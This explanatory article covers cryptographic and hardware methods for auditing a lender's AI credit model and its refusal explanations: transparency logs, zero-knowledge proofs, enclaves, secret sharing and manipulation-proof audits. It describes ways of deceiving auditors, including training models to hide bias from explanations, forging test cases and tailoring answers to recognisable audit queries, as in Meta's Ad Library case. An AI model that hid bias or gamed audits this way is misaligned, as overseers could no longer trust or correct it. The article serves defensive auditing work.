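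The lender could avoid this by falsifying the inputs until version 6 gave the answer it wanted. The applicant would notice if her receipt wrongly listed her income as £20,000. She would be much less likely to notice a false value for something she cannot observe, such as the lender's internal fraud score.

Honest mistakes are also awkward because the lender cannot quietly correct an entry. A software bug put incorrect data into two entries in one of IPng's certificate logs, and IPng retired that log in September 2025 and replaced it. A lender that records a wrong income should add a dated correction and leave the original visible.

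### Missing and invented entries

The lender can also leave a decision out of the log. An applicant with a signed receipt has evidence against the lender if it cannot provide an inclusion proof. When many decisions are missing, only a few applicants need to check. Suppose the lender issues receipts to everyone but leaves 1,000 decisions out of the log, and each affected applicant has a 2% chance of checking. The lender is then almost certain to be caught. But if it leaves out only one decision, there is a 98% chance that nobody notices.

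An applicant who never received a receipt has nothing to check. Under Certificate Transparency, browsers can reject certificates that lack a signed timestamp, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log every certificate they issue. Loan applications don't pass through a browser that could enforce such a rule, so the law would have to make it a violation to refuse an applicant without issuing a receipt. The lender should also issue a first receipt when the application arrives, before it knows the outcome. Applicants would then expect a second receipt, and the regulator could look for applications with no recorded decision.

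Invented entries are harder to detect. Kroll and colleagues warn that whoever runs the visa lottery could enter people who don't exist and give their places to favoured applicants. A lender accused of marking down applicants from one postcode could log imaginary borrowers from that postcode and approve them all. A hash would not expose the fake entries, but the regulator could contact the people named in a random sample of entries.

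### New versions and erased data

The lender needs a new commitment each time it retrains its model or changes a setting, before it uses the new version. It must also keep each old version and its opening key for as long as someone might dispute a decision. Kroll and colleagues point out that some systems update themselves after every decision, so a description of the model is immediately out of date. A lender with such a system would have to log each update, or record the starting model and the sequence of all later cases, so that an auditor could rebuild the model that scored the applicant.

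A permanent log also seems to conflict with the right to erasure, which the GDPR grants in some circumstances. The lender can reduce the conflict by putting only hashes in the log and keeping personal data elsewhere. To erase someone's data, it deletes the data and the opening key. Outsiders cannot use the remaining hash to test guesses about the data. A data-protection authority might still regard that hash as personal data, particularly if somebody else has a copy of the key. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system for governments that prevents back-dating but allows "accountable deletion". The system hides the contents of records even from someone with unlimited computing power.

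Erasure could also give the lender an excuse to destroy evidence, so the lender should log the date and reason for each deletion, and delete nothing relevant once a complaint arrives. The background data used for explanations describe real applicants. If the lender seals these data in one file with the model, erasing one person's details makes the whole commitment impossible to open. The lender can avoid this by committing to each background record separately, although an auditor who recomputes an old explanation without the erased record may get slightly different weights.

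## Proving an explanation without revealing the model

The regulator can make the lender open the commitment to its model and then rerun the model, but the refused applicant can't, and a lender that guards its model will resist showing it to an auditor of her choice. A zero-knowledge proof would let her check the lender's calculation herself without seeing the model. It proves that someone correctly carried out a computation on hidden data, and reveals nothing else about the data.

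*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of an agency that pays a benefit to citizens who earn under $30,000. A citizen, the prover, shows the agency, the verifier, that she qualifies without disclosing her income. In the loan case, the lender is the prover, the applicant is the verifier, and the secret is the model's weights.

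A zero-knowledge proof system must have three properties. Completeness means that an honest lender can always convince an honest applicant of a true statement. Soundness, which protects the applicant, means that a lender has only a negligible chance of convincing her of a false statement, however it cheats. Zero knowledge, which protects the lender, means that the applicant learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true, even if she breaks the rules to find out more.

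### How a short proof covers a long calculation

Software first rewrites the calculation as an arithmetic circuit, a list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do at 12. The lender must then prove that it knows secret values that make every step of the circuit correct. These values include the weights and all the intermediate results.

Many systems encode all the steps of the calculation in a polynomial, and the lender commits to it. The applicant then checks the polynomial at a few random points. Checking every step herself would reveal the model and take as long as the original calculation.

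This works because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is one million and the point is chosen at random from 2⁶⁴ possibilities, a false polynomial has at most about a one in 18 trillion chance of matching the correct one there. Random masking keeps the revealed values from giving away the weights. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, consider it particularly important that verifying usually takes much less computation than proving, since the verifier may have only a small computer.

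The lender must not know the random points before it commits, or it could build a false polynomial that passes at those points. The applicant could choose them in a live exchange, but most systems compute them from a hash of everything the lender has committed to so far. The lender can then produce the proof alone, as a file that the applicant can check at any time and forward to an auditor or a court.

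### From her random number to a proof

ExpProof, by Yadav and colleagues, applies this technique to LIME. Before any application arrives, the lender publishes separate commitments to its model's weights and to a random number, r_p. It must disclose the model's architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers). It can either publish LIME's settings or commit to them.

The applicant sends the lender a random number, r_v. The lender adds it to its own number, r_p, to get a key, k = r_p + r_v, and a hash function turns this key into the random draws that LIME needs for its invented applicants. Kroll and colleagues recommended this kind of shared seed, which neither side can control. The lender could still claim a technical fault and ask her for a second number, so the rules should allow only one number per application.

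LIME also needs the model's output for every invented applicant. With 300 invented applicants and the real one, the lender has to prove 301 runs of the model. The proof shows that every run used the weights behind the published commitment. Since one of those runs produced the real applicant's decision, the lender can't refuse her with one model and explain the refusal with another.

In its standard form, LIME gives an invented applicant z the weight

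π(z) = exp(−distance² / σ²)

where the distance is between z and the real applicant, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A circuit that can only add and multiply has no direct way to calculate an exponential. ExpProof therefore uses a lookup table, a list of inputs with their exponentials already worked out, and the lender proves that every pair it used is in the list. A second table converts evenly spread random numbers into numbers that follow a bell curve. Each table has 200,000 rows.

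### Checking the weights without solving for them

LIME's last step finds the weights w that make the following quantity as small as possible:

l(w) = (1/2n) Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + α Σ |wⱼ|

Here n is the number of invented applicants and f is the lender's model. The first part measures how badly the weights predict the model's outputs. The second part, scaled by the setting α, penalises large weights and pushes unimportant ones to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. Statisticians call this method LASSO.

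A computer usually solves a LASSO problem by adjusting the weights repeatedly until they stop improving. Putting every adjustment into the circuit would take a lot of computation, so the lender solves the problem outside the proof, using any software, and proves only that its answer is good enough. Checking an answer takes much less work than finding it, as with a sudoku.

The check relies on a second function, g(v), called the dual. As long as v stays within certain limits, g(v) is never higher than the smallest possible value of l. If w* is the best possible set of weights, then

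g(v) ≤ l(w*) ≤ l(w)

The difference l(w) − g(v) is the duality gap. If it is small, l(w) must be close to the minimum, even though the applicant never sees the minimum.

For example, suppose there is only one weight and l(w) = ½(w − 3)² + |w|. The dual is g(v) = −½v² − 3v, for v between −1 and 1. The lender submits w = 2.1 and v = −1, which give l = 2.505 and g = 2.5. No weight can bring l below 2.5, so the lender's answer is within 0.005 of the best possible value. The applicant's software has to evaluate two short formulas, and it makes no difference how the lender found w and v.

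The circuit works with rounded numbers, so the lender can't reach the exact minimum and the rules must allow some tolerance. In the example, a tolerance of 0.005 accepts any weight from 1.9 to 2.1. If income and length of employment had almost equal weights, a lender could use this tolerance to choose which ranked first. The tolerance is one of ExpProof's public settings, and a regulator should insist that it is small compared with the differences that matter in refusal letters.

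Finally, the lender proves that the factors it reports have the largest weights. The applicant receives the decision, the explanation and a single proof that covers all these steps.

### What ExpProof costs

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets, Adult (income data with 14 inputs), Credit (23 inputs) and German Credit (20 inputs). For each dataset, they trained a neural network with two layers of 16 units and a random forest that combined the answers of five or six decision trees. LIME used 300 invented applicants and reported five factors. The server had 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, and they did not explicitly split the work between processors. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places reduced accuracy by about 1%.

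A variant called BorderLIME is meant for applicants who are far from the cut-off. If the model refuses all 300 invented applicants, LIME has no approvals to compare with the refusals, so its weights mean little. BorderLIME starts from the applicant and moves in small steps in several random directions until the decision changes. It then runs LIME around the nearest point where that happened. In tests, BorderLIME's explanations predicted the models' decisions at least as well as LIME's, but the lender also has to prove that it carried out the search correctly.

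| Model | Method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

These figures are for a version that gives all invented applicants equal weight, whatever their distance, and so avoids the exponential. With the exponential, LIME proofs for the networks took up to about 1.5 minutes.

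The applicant's share of the work is trivial, and the lender's is manageable. A lender that refuses 10,000 people a month would keep one such server busy for about eight days a month. But 300 invented applicants is a small sample, so a different random number from the applicant could have produced somewhat different weights. Averaging 100 runs would make the weights more stable, as it does for SHAP, but each letter would then take almost two hours, and the lender would need 27 servers running day and night.

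The lender could instead choose an explanation method that takes less computation to prove. *ZK-VALUE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related problem, using Shapley values to divide a payment among organisations that supply training data. The marketplace that divides the payment earns a fee and could favour a large client. Standard methods measure the distance between every pair of records, which takes a lot of computation to prove. *ZK-VALUE* sorts similar records into groups and counts them, and its proofs were 12.6 to 68.1 times faster than those of earlier specialised systems. Anyone can check a proof in under 4.6 seconds without seeing the data.

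Yadav and colleagues would like to see explanation methods designed so that their explanations take little computation to prove. A lender might then adopt a method for that reason even if it explains the model badly, so somebody should first compare its explanations with those of established methods.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid ExpProof proof establishes the procedure claim. It also establishes the model claim if all applicants receive proofs that refer to the same published commitment.

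The proof does not establish that the explanation is faithful to the model. Yadav and colleagues measured faithfulness by checking how often the explanations and models agreed on 1,000 nearby cases, but they did this outside the proof. The circuit already contains the model's outputs for the 300 invented applicants, so a lender could probably prove how often the explanation predicts those outputs correctly with little extra computation.

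A counterfactual is much easier to prove faithful than a set of feature weights. The lender runs the model twice, once on the real application and once with an income of £45,000, and proves that the same model refused the first and approved the second. The applicant then knows that the £45,000 statement is true of the model, and neither side needs LIME. She could also choose an income or postcode herself and ask for a proof of the result. The lender would have to limit such requests, because each proof hides the model's weights but reveals its answer, and someone with enough answers could build a copy of the model.

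Nor does the proof show that the input was true. Like a log entry, it can rest on a mistake in her credit file.

ExpProof also depends on a kind of commitment, called KZG, that needs a one-off setup with a secret number. Anyone who kept that number could forge proofs, so the lender must not run the setup alone. Usually, many people contribute to the secret, which is safe if at least one of them destroys their part. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend proof systems that need no such secret.

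### Proofs of training and fairness

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could train the model to make biased decisions and give explanations that hide the bias. The usual method is to penalize the model during training for explanations that reveal the bias. The lender would then follow every step of ExpProof honestly, and the proof would be valid.

The suggested remedy is a proof of training, which shows that the weights came from running a declared procedure on a dataset the lender had committed to. An auditor who reads the declared procedure would see the added penalty. But a lender can get a biased model without any penalty by training on years of biased decisions, and the training data stay hidden. A 2024 protocol called ZkAudit partly addresses this problem. A developer proves the training, then answers auditors' questions about the hidden data or model with a proof for each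 answer, though the auditors still have to think of the right questions.

Proving training takes much more work than proving a single output, because training repeats the model's calculations over a large dataset. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research concerned outputs and that training remained underexplored. More recently, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reported proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Each time covers only one challenge of 512 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and excludes the time needed to commit to the weights.

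A proof of fairness supports part of the justification claim. In 2023, Shamsabadi and colleagues published a way to prove that a decision tree was trained fairly, without revealing the tree or its data. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) introduced OATH, which leaves the training out of the proof. The lender trains its model however it likes, commits to the results, and proves that they satisfy a fairness rule. OATH works for any model that compares a score with a cut-off, as the lender's does.

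The value of such a proof depends on who chose the test cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns that a lender can forge the test cases if it supplies them. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the cases after the lender has committed to its model. OATH has a second safeguard, in which the auditor also receives commitments to real customers' applications and decisions and can later demand a proof that those decisions were fair.

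*FairProof* (2024) demonstrated fairness certificates for small neural networks on tabular data. *FairZK* (2025) assesses fairness from the model's weights and some summary information about the inputs, without using individual test cases. It took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a network with 47 million parameters, which is probably more than a credit model needs. But such a proof concerns groups of people, so the applicant can't learn from it whether her own letter is true.

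### The largest models in 2026

ExpProof's networks have fewer than 1,000 parameters each, and its underlying software does not scale easily to language models. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that the software ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine when applied to a modest transformer, the type of network that most language models use.

Specialised systems have advanced much further. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from a language model with seven billion parameters, and calls such proofs impractical. A year later, the largest model with reasonably fast published proofs was Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses around 17 billion for each token. Those proofs came from FlashProve, a system that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026.

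Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports performance figures for FlashProve. On one H100, a graphics processor made for data centres, it handles about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes roughly nine seconds. The proof is about 18.8 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Proving takes around 70 to 95 times as much processor time as ordinary use of the model.

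*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system for a model with 32 billion parameters. It proves a request of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
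|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use per token | 32 billion |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What it checks | One token by default | The whole reply |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to verify | 17 s | 19 s for 4,096 tokens |

Both systems prove the output of a modified model that calculates only in whole numbers. Language models normally use decimals, and their rounding can vary between machines. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version of Maverick and found none that matched its top choice at every token. A lender would therefore have to make its real decisions with the whole-number model. Solberg found that this model's top choice matched the original's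 for 86.3% of tokens. On two newer models, the whole-number version scored within two percentage points of the original on standard knowledge and arithmetic tests.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic also warns that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Its fast verification program lacks a formal guarantee. The team wrote a slower verifier that is mathematically proven to accept only what the protocol allows, and the two programs agreed on every test. But Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that its paper, its formal protocol and its working code all describe the same system. An applicant who verifies a proof therefore still relies on whoever checked the software.

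Some researchers accept weaker guarantees to reduce computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to the model's intermediate results and then reveals those along a path through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. The method relies on assumptions about how models differ, and it discloses some of the weights.

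Suppose a lender had a model like Maverick read each application and answer "approve" or "refuse". FlashProve could prove the decision with its default check of a single token. Proving a LIME explanation would take 301 runs. At FlashProve's published speed, with no savings from combining the proofs, the lender would need about 47 minutes on one H100, and the applicant would have to download 5.7 GB of proofs and take 85 minutes to check them. The counterfactual about £45,000 needs only two runs, which would take the lender under 20 seconds to prove and the applicant about 34 seconds to check.

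## Sharing the check through protected hardware or divided secrets

A zero-knowledge proof hides the lender's model from the applicant, but it does not help an auditor who also has data to keep secret. Suppose the auditor has 200 test applications that record each person's gender and ethnicity. The auditor has promised those people confidentiality, and a lender that saw the applications in advance could prepare its answers. The lender refuses to hand over the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of outside testing protect the tester's secrets particularly poorly.

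The two sides can still run the test together. They can load everything into protected hardware that neither can look inside, or split their secrets into random pieces and calculate with the pieces.

### How a chip vouches for a program

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that can report which program it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties can use one.

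The enclave must be isolated from its host, the company that owns the computer. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The host sees only scrambled data, even if it physically inspects the memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

Measurement records which software is running. As the enclave loads, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, so the hashes cover everything from the start-up code to the audit program.

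The chip then puts the hashes in a report and signs it, which is called attestation. It signs with a private key derived from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip, so anyone can check that a genuine chip signed the report. The report includes a public key that the enclave has just created, and only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with it.

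Before sending anything, the lender and the auditor each check the report's signature and compare its hashes with those of the program they agreed on. They also check that the report contains a random number they just supplied, which stops anyone from replaying an old report.

Matching hashes give little assurance if nobody has read the program. It might copy the auditor's data to the lender, or let an administrator log in and change it. Trask and colleagues therefore build almost all the software from public source code, so that every build produces an identical file. Anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes, and a single published mismatch is enough to expose a substitute.

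The lender may also want to keep some of its own code secret, such as the code that prepares applications for the model. It can redact those lines if the enclave restricts them to a list of approved operations, none of which can send data out.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit of AI models around enclaves. It has three steps:

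1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the audit hardware, the developer loads it into an enclave that makes a smaller version by storing the weights less precisely. The attestation links the two versions. The developer can skip this step for a small model.
2. **Audit.** The developer loads the encrypted model into a new enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test program and test data. The enclave runs the tests, releases one overall result and shuts down. A public log receives an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, program and data.
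3. **Use.** Customers send their questions to a model in another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the question, the model and the audit result.

The last step would be especially valuable to the refused applicant, because her receipt alone does not prove that version 6 produced her score. If the lender scored every application in an enclave, the chip's signature would be evidence that version 6 was used.

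Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors, and had to compress the weights to four bits each. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three public test sets, which covered general knowledge, news summaries and toxic messages. The table compares running the model in the enclave with running it on the same number of processor cores outside an enclave, and with running a more precise version on a graphics processor.

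| | Enclave | Same cores, no enclave | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself reduced the speed by only a tenth, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the slowdown came from running without a graphics processor. In the enclave, 10,000 tokens take about an hour and a half, compared with 50 seconds on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report that ordinary processors without an enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor. At their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the graphics processor.

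Newer graphics processors have their own enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues expect these to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, whereas Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 NVIDIA article for a figure below 5%. Very large models remain a problem because an enclave could not span several graphics processors when Schnabl and colleagues wrote.

### Checking the refusal letter in an enclave

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on benchmark scores, not explanations, so using it to check the applicant's letter would go beyond what they tested. But they expect it to work for other kinds of AI. For example, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit. A credit model is also much smaller than Llama and would run quickly on ordinary processors.

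The lender would load version 6 of its model and the opening key, and the applicant would load the data and keys that came with her receipt. The program would first recompute the commitments and stop if they did not match the published ones. It would then score her application, rerun LIME with the recorded settings and random seed, and try an income of £45,000 and a different postcode. Its output could be as short as this:

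| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Version 6 gives the recorded score of 0.58 | Yes |
| LIME gives the weights in the letter | Yes |
| Version 6 approves her at £45,000 | Yes |
| Version 6 approves her with the other postcode | Yes |

She would learn from these results that the letter is accurate but leaves out her postcode. The lender would know in advance which tests the program runs, but it could not adjust a model it had already committed to. The program should release only short answers like these, because they make the model harder to copy than exact scores would.

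An enclave could also let an auditor study a model's internal activity. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs programs in enclaves, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. The auditor can record this activity and alter it to see what changes, while the system restricts and monitors the data that leaves.

### The chip maker and the host

Everyone who relies on an attestation trusts the chip maker. If the secret numbers leaked or the manufacturer certified a fake chip, somebody could forge attestations. The parties also can't inspect the chip's lowest layers of software because they are closed-source. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator cannot tamper with them to target one victim. Researchers have published several attacks on such hardware, so anyone verifying an attestation should reject versions with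 known flaws.

Trask and colleagues argue that the host and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. This argument is much weaker when one company fills both roles. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon was both the host and the hardware vendor, so the lender and auditor would have had to trust Amazon alone.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several vendors so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. But each extra enclave holds another copy of the secrets, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Repeating the audit would therefore help the applicant while exposing mainly the lender to the added risk.

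The party that rents the enclave can switch it off, so a lender that expected a bad result could stop the check halfway and blame a fault. The enclave publishes an attestation before it receives any data, and if the log keeps that entry, an abandoned check will show up as an entry without a result. The regulator could then require the lender to explain the missing result or repeat the check.

### Splitting a number into shares

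Secret sharing needs no special hardware. The owner of a number splits it into random pieces, called shares, and gives each one to a different computer. Suppose the lender splits the number 7 among three servers. The arithmetic is modulo 101, so 101 counts as 0 and 102 as 1. The lender picks two shares at random, say 58 and 90, and chooses the third so that the total is 7. The third share is 61, because 58 + 90 + 61 = 209, which is 7 more than twice 101.

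Somebody who sees only the shares 58 and 90 learns nothing about the secret, 7. The missing share is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. If it were 0, the secret would be 47, if it were 1, the secret would be 48, and so on through all 101 possibilities. The same is true of any two shares. More computing power would not help, because two shares contain no information about the secret.

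The servers can still add secret numbers. If the auditor shares the number 5 in the same way, each server adds the two shares it holds.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7 | 58 | 90 | 61 | 7 |
| Shares of 5 | 13 | 77 | 16 | 5 |
| Sum | 71 | 66 | 77 | 12 |

Anyone who receives all three sums can work out that the total is 12, but not that it came from 7 and 5.

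A credit model also multiplies its weights by the applicant's details. The servers can do this if each holds two of the three shares of every number. Server 1 holds the first and second shares, server 2 the second and third, and server 3 the third and first. Multiplying 7 by 5 means multiplying each share of 7 by each share of 5, which gives nine products. Server 1 can calculate 58 × 13, 58 × 77 and 90 × 13, which add up to 27 modulo 101. The other servers calculate three products each and get 38 and 71. The three results total 136, which is 35 modulo 101, the product of 7 and 5. The servers then exchange messages to turn this result into new shares for the next step.

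Multiparty computation means calculating jointly on secret inputs. Additions and multiplications are enough to run many models, although comparing a score with a cut-off takes more steps.

### A fairness audit on shares

*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) used multiparty computation to audit a model trained on the German credit dataset. The model was a simple weighted formula with 47 parameters, and the auditor's data covered 200 people and included their gender. The servers used shares of the model and the data to calculate how often the model gave men and women a favourable result. Only the auditor learned the two rates, which matched what an ordinary calculation would give.

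The time depended on how much dishonesty the method had to withstand.

| Who does the calculation | Everyone follows the instructions | Safe even if someone breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers, at most one dishonest | 1.4 s | 6.4 s |
| Lender and auditor, each trusting only itself | 3.3 s | 239 s |

In the most cautious arrangement, the audit therefore took four minutes. A lender with a model this simple could hardly refuse an annual audit as too expensive. Larger models can take far longer. When Pentyala and colleagues tested an image classifier with 1.48 million parameters on 56 images, the audit took between 30 seconds and almost 12 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model.

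They did not test explanations. LIME with 5,000 invented applicants needs 25 times as many model runs as their audit of 200 people. If the time grows in proportion to the number of runs, they would take between about half a minute and 100 minutes, and the servers would still have to fit LIME's weights. Testing one counterfactual would be much quicker.

In the three-server version, any two servers that pool their shares can rebuild both the model and the auditor's data, possibly without anyone else finding out. Neither version by itself stops the lender from sharing a fairer model than the one it uses. The servers could hash the shared model and compare the result with the lender's commitment, but calculating the hash from shares adds a lot of computation.

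### Records that two parties can open together

The same shares can control who opens a sealed record. When the lender decides an application, it encrypts the full record and splits the key among the regulator, an auditor and a representative of applicants. If the key were 7, the regulator would receive 58 and 90, the auditor 90 and 61, and the representative 61 and 58. Each lacks one share, but any two together have all three. The record therefore opens only if at least two of the three parties agree, an arrangement called threshold access.

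A lender can then no longer keep the record closed by deleting its own copy of the key, as long as somebody else stores the encrypted file. The arrangement also still works if one holder loses its shares. With a two-of-two rule, either holder could block every investigation by losing or withholding its share.

Giving each holder several shares becomes clumsy in larger groups. With a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, each holder needs only one number. The lender draws a line that starts at the secret, 7, and rises by a random amount at each step, say 20. The three holders get the next points on the line, 27, 47 and 67. Any two of them can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7. A holder with one point can't, because a line through it could start anywhere. To require three holders, the lender uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

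The lender should use a new key for every record, or two holders who opened one applicant's record could read everybody else's. The lender might also hand out shares of the wrong key. The holders would discover this only when they tried to open a record, so they should open a few at random every month. Threshold access protects the applicant's privacy only if the holders are independent enough not to open her record without good reason.

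If the holders have shares of the record's contents instead of the key, they can run the check on those shares and reveal only the result, without opening the record.

### Choosing between the techniques

| | Protected hardware | Secret sharing | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Close to normal for small models; about 110 times slower than a graphics processor in the Llama prototype | Seconds to minutes for a 47-parameter model; up to 12 hours for a small image model | About 1 to 8 minutes to prove one LIME explanation of a small model |
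| Secrecy | Hides both sides' material while the chip is secure | Hides both sides' material unless too many servers pool their shares | Hides the model from the applicant, but not her test cases from the lender |
| Who must cooperate | Lender, auditor and host | Lender, auditor and any outside servers, which must all be online together | Lender only; anyone can check the proof later |
| Whom one must still trust | Chip maker, host and whoever reviewed the program | Enough of the servers, or only one's own computer in the two-party version | Whoever checked the proof software, and sometimes the people who ran the setup |

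*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* objects to all three. It notes that cryptographic methods usually need the audited company's active cooperation and may take a lot of computing, and that the need to trust a hardware manufacturer limits regulators' use of enclaves.

The refused applicant could show a court an attestation or a proof, but the result of a multiparty computation normally convinces only those who took part. Secret sharing is more useful to an equality body that wants to test the lender's model with confidential data on ethnicity and would rather not rely on a chip maker. If the lender used a large language model, an enclave would be the most practical of the three methods for a long series of tests.

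### Audits that companies have allowed

The non-profit OpenMined has run several outside audits with software that protects both sides' data. In 2023, it let four external researchers study the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. The companies kept the data on their own servers, and the researchers submitted questions and received answers without seeing the data itself. OpenDP, whose software protected users' privacy, says LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows.

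OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the researchers found LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations. The researchers also found that Dailymotion did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*).

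This project relied on differential privacy rather than enclaves or secret sharing. Differential privacy adds small random errors to the results so that nobody can learn much about any one person. It works well for questions about millions of users, but it would obscure how the model treated the loan applicant, which is what she wants to know. The researchers also had to trust the companies to load the real data.

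OpenMined later moved to enclaves. In a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, the test took under two hours, but it used a public model and public questions rather than real secrets. In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outside evaluators test one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with unpublished prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. Google owned both the model and the cloud service that hosted the enclave, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers to keep their prompts secret from Google.

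Beers and Toner conclude that secrecy is no longer a conclusive reason for companies to keep researchers out. But in the deployments they describe, the company could reject any question, and they suggest laws that would make companies accept important research they might otherwise decline. A regulator that could demand a copy of the lender's model could offer a check in an enclave instead, which would give the lender a good reason to agree.

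## Tests to which the operator cannot tailor its answers

Many auditors will have only black-box access to the lender's model. If the lender can recognise their test applications, it can tailor its answers, as Casper and colleagues warned. The audit then shows only how the lender treats auditors. For example, the lender could approve test applications from men and women at similar rates while still refusing a larger share of its female customers than of its male customers.

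An operator can often recognise a test easily. Regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025).

### Searches that Meta could predict

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs the Ad Library, a public database where anyone can search its advertisements by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using these searches as a simple test of how well Meta removed scams. A Reuters report of 31 December 2025, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes the company's response, based on internal Meta documents.

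Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most to find scam advertisements in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. After a few months they found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing. Japan did not adopt the rule Meta had feared, which would have required the company to verify every advertiser's identity.

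Meta then used the method elsewhere. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication that also carried the Reuters report, quotes a document about keyword lists for each country that were "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta's spokesman replied that this was not misleading, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Those scams did disappear, but the searches no longer gave regulators a fair sample of what users saw. If 1,000 scams were running and 100 matched the usual search terms, deleting those 100 would leave the searches with no results while 900 scams kept running. To learn about the other 900, regulators would have needed search terms that Meta could not predict.

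### How two answers can hide a gap

An auditor who wants to know whether a lender treats men and women alike can measure the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups' approval rates:

d = P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman)

Suppose the auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women. The lender's model approves 120 of the men (60%) and 98 of the women (49%), a gap of 11 percentage points. If the regulator tolerates a gap of up to 10 points, the lender fails, but it would pass if it reported two of the refused women as approved.

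*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* proves that a lender must alter at least (|d| − ε) · n_min answers to pass such an audit, where ε is the tolerance and n_min is the number of applications from the smaller group. In this example, the minimum is 0.01 × 200, or two. If women had sent only 40 of the 400 applications, one altered answer could be enough.

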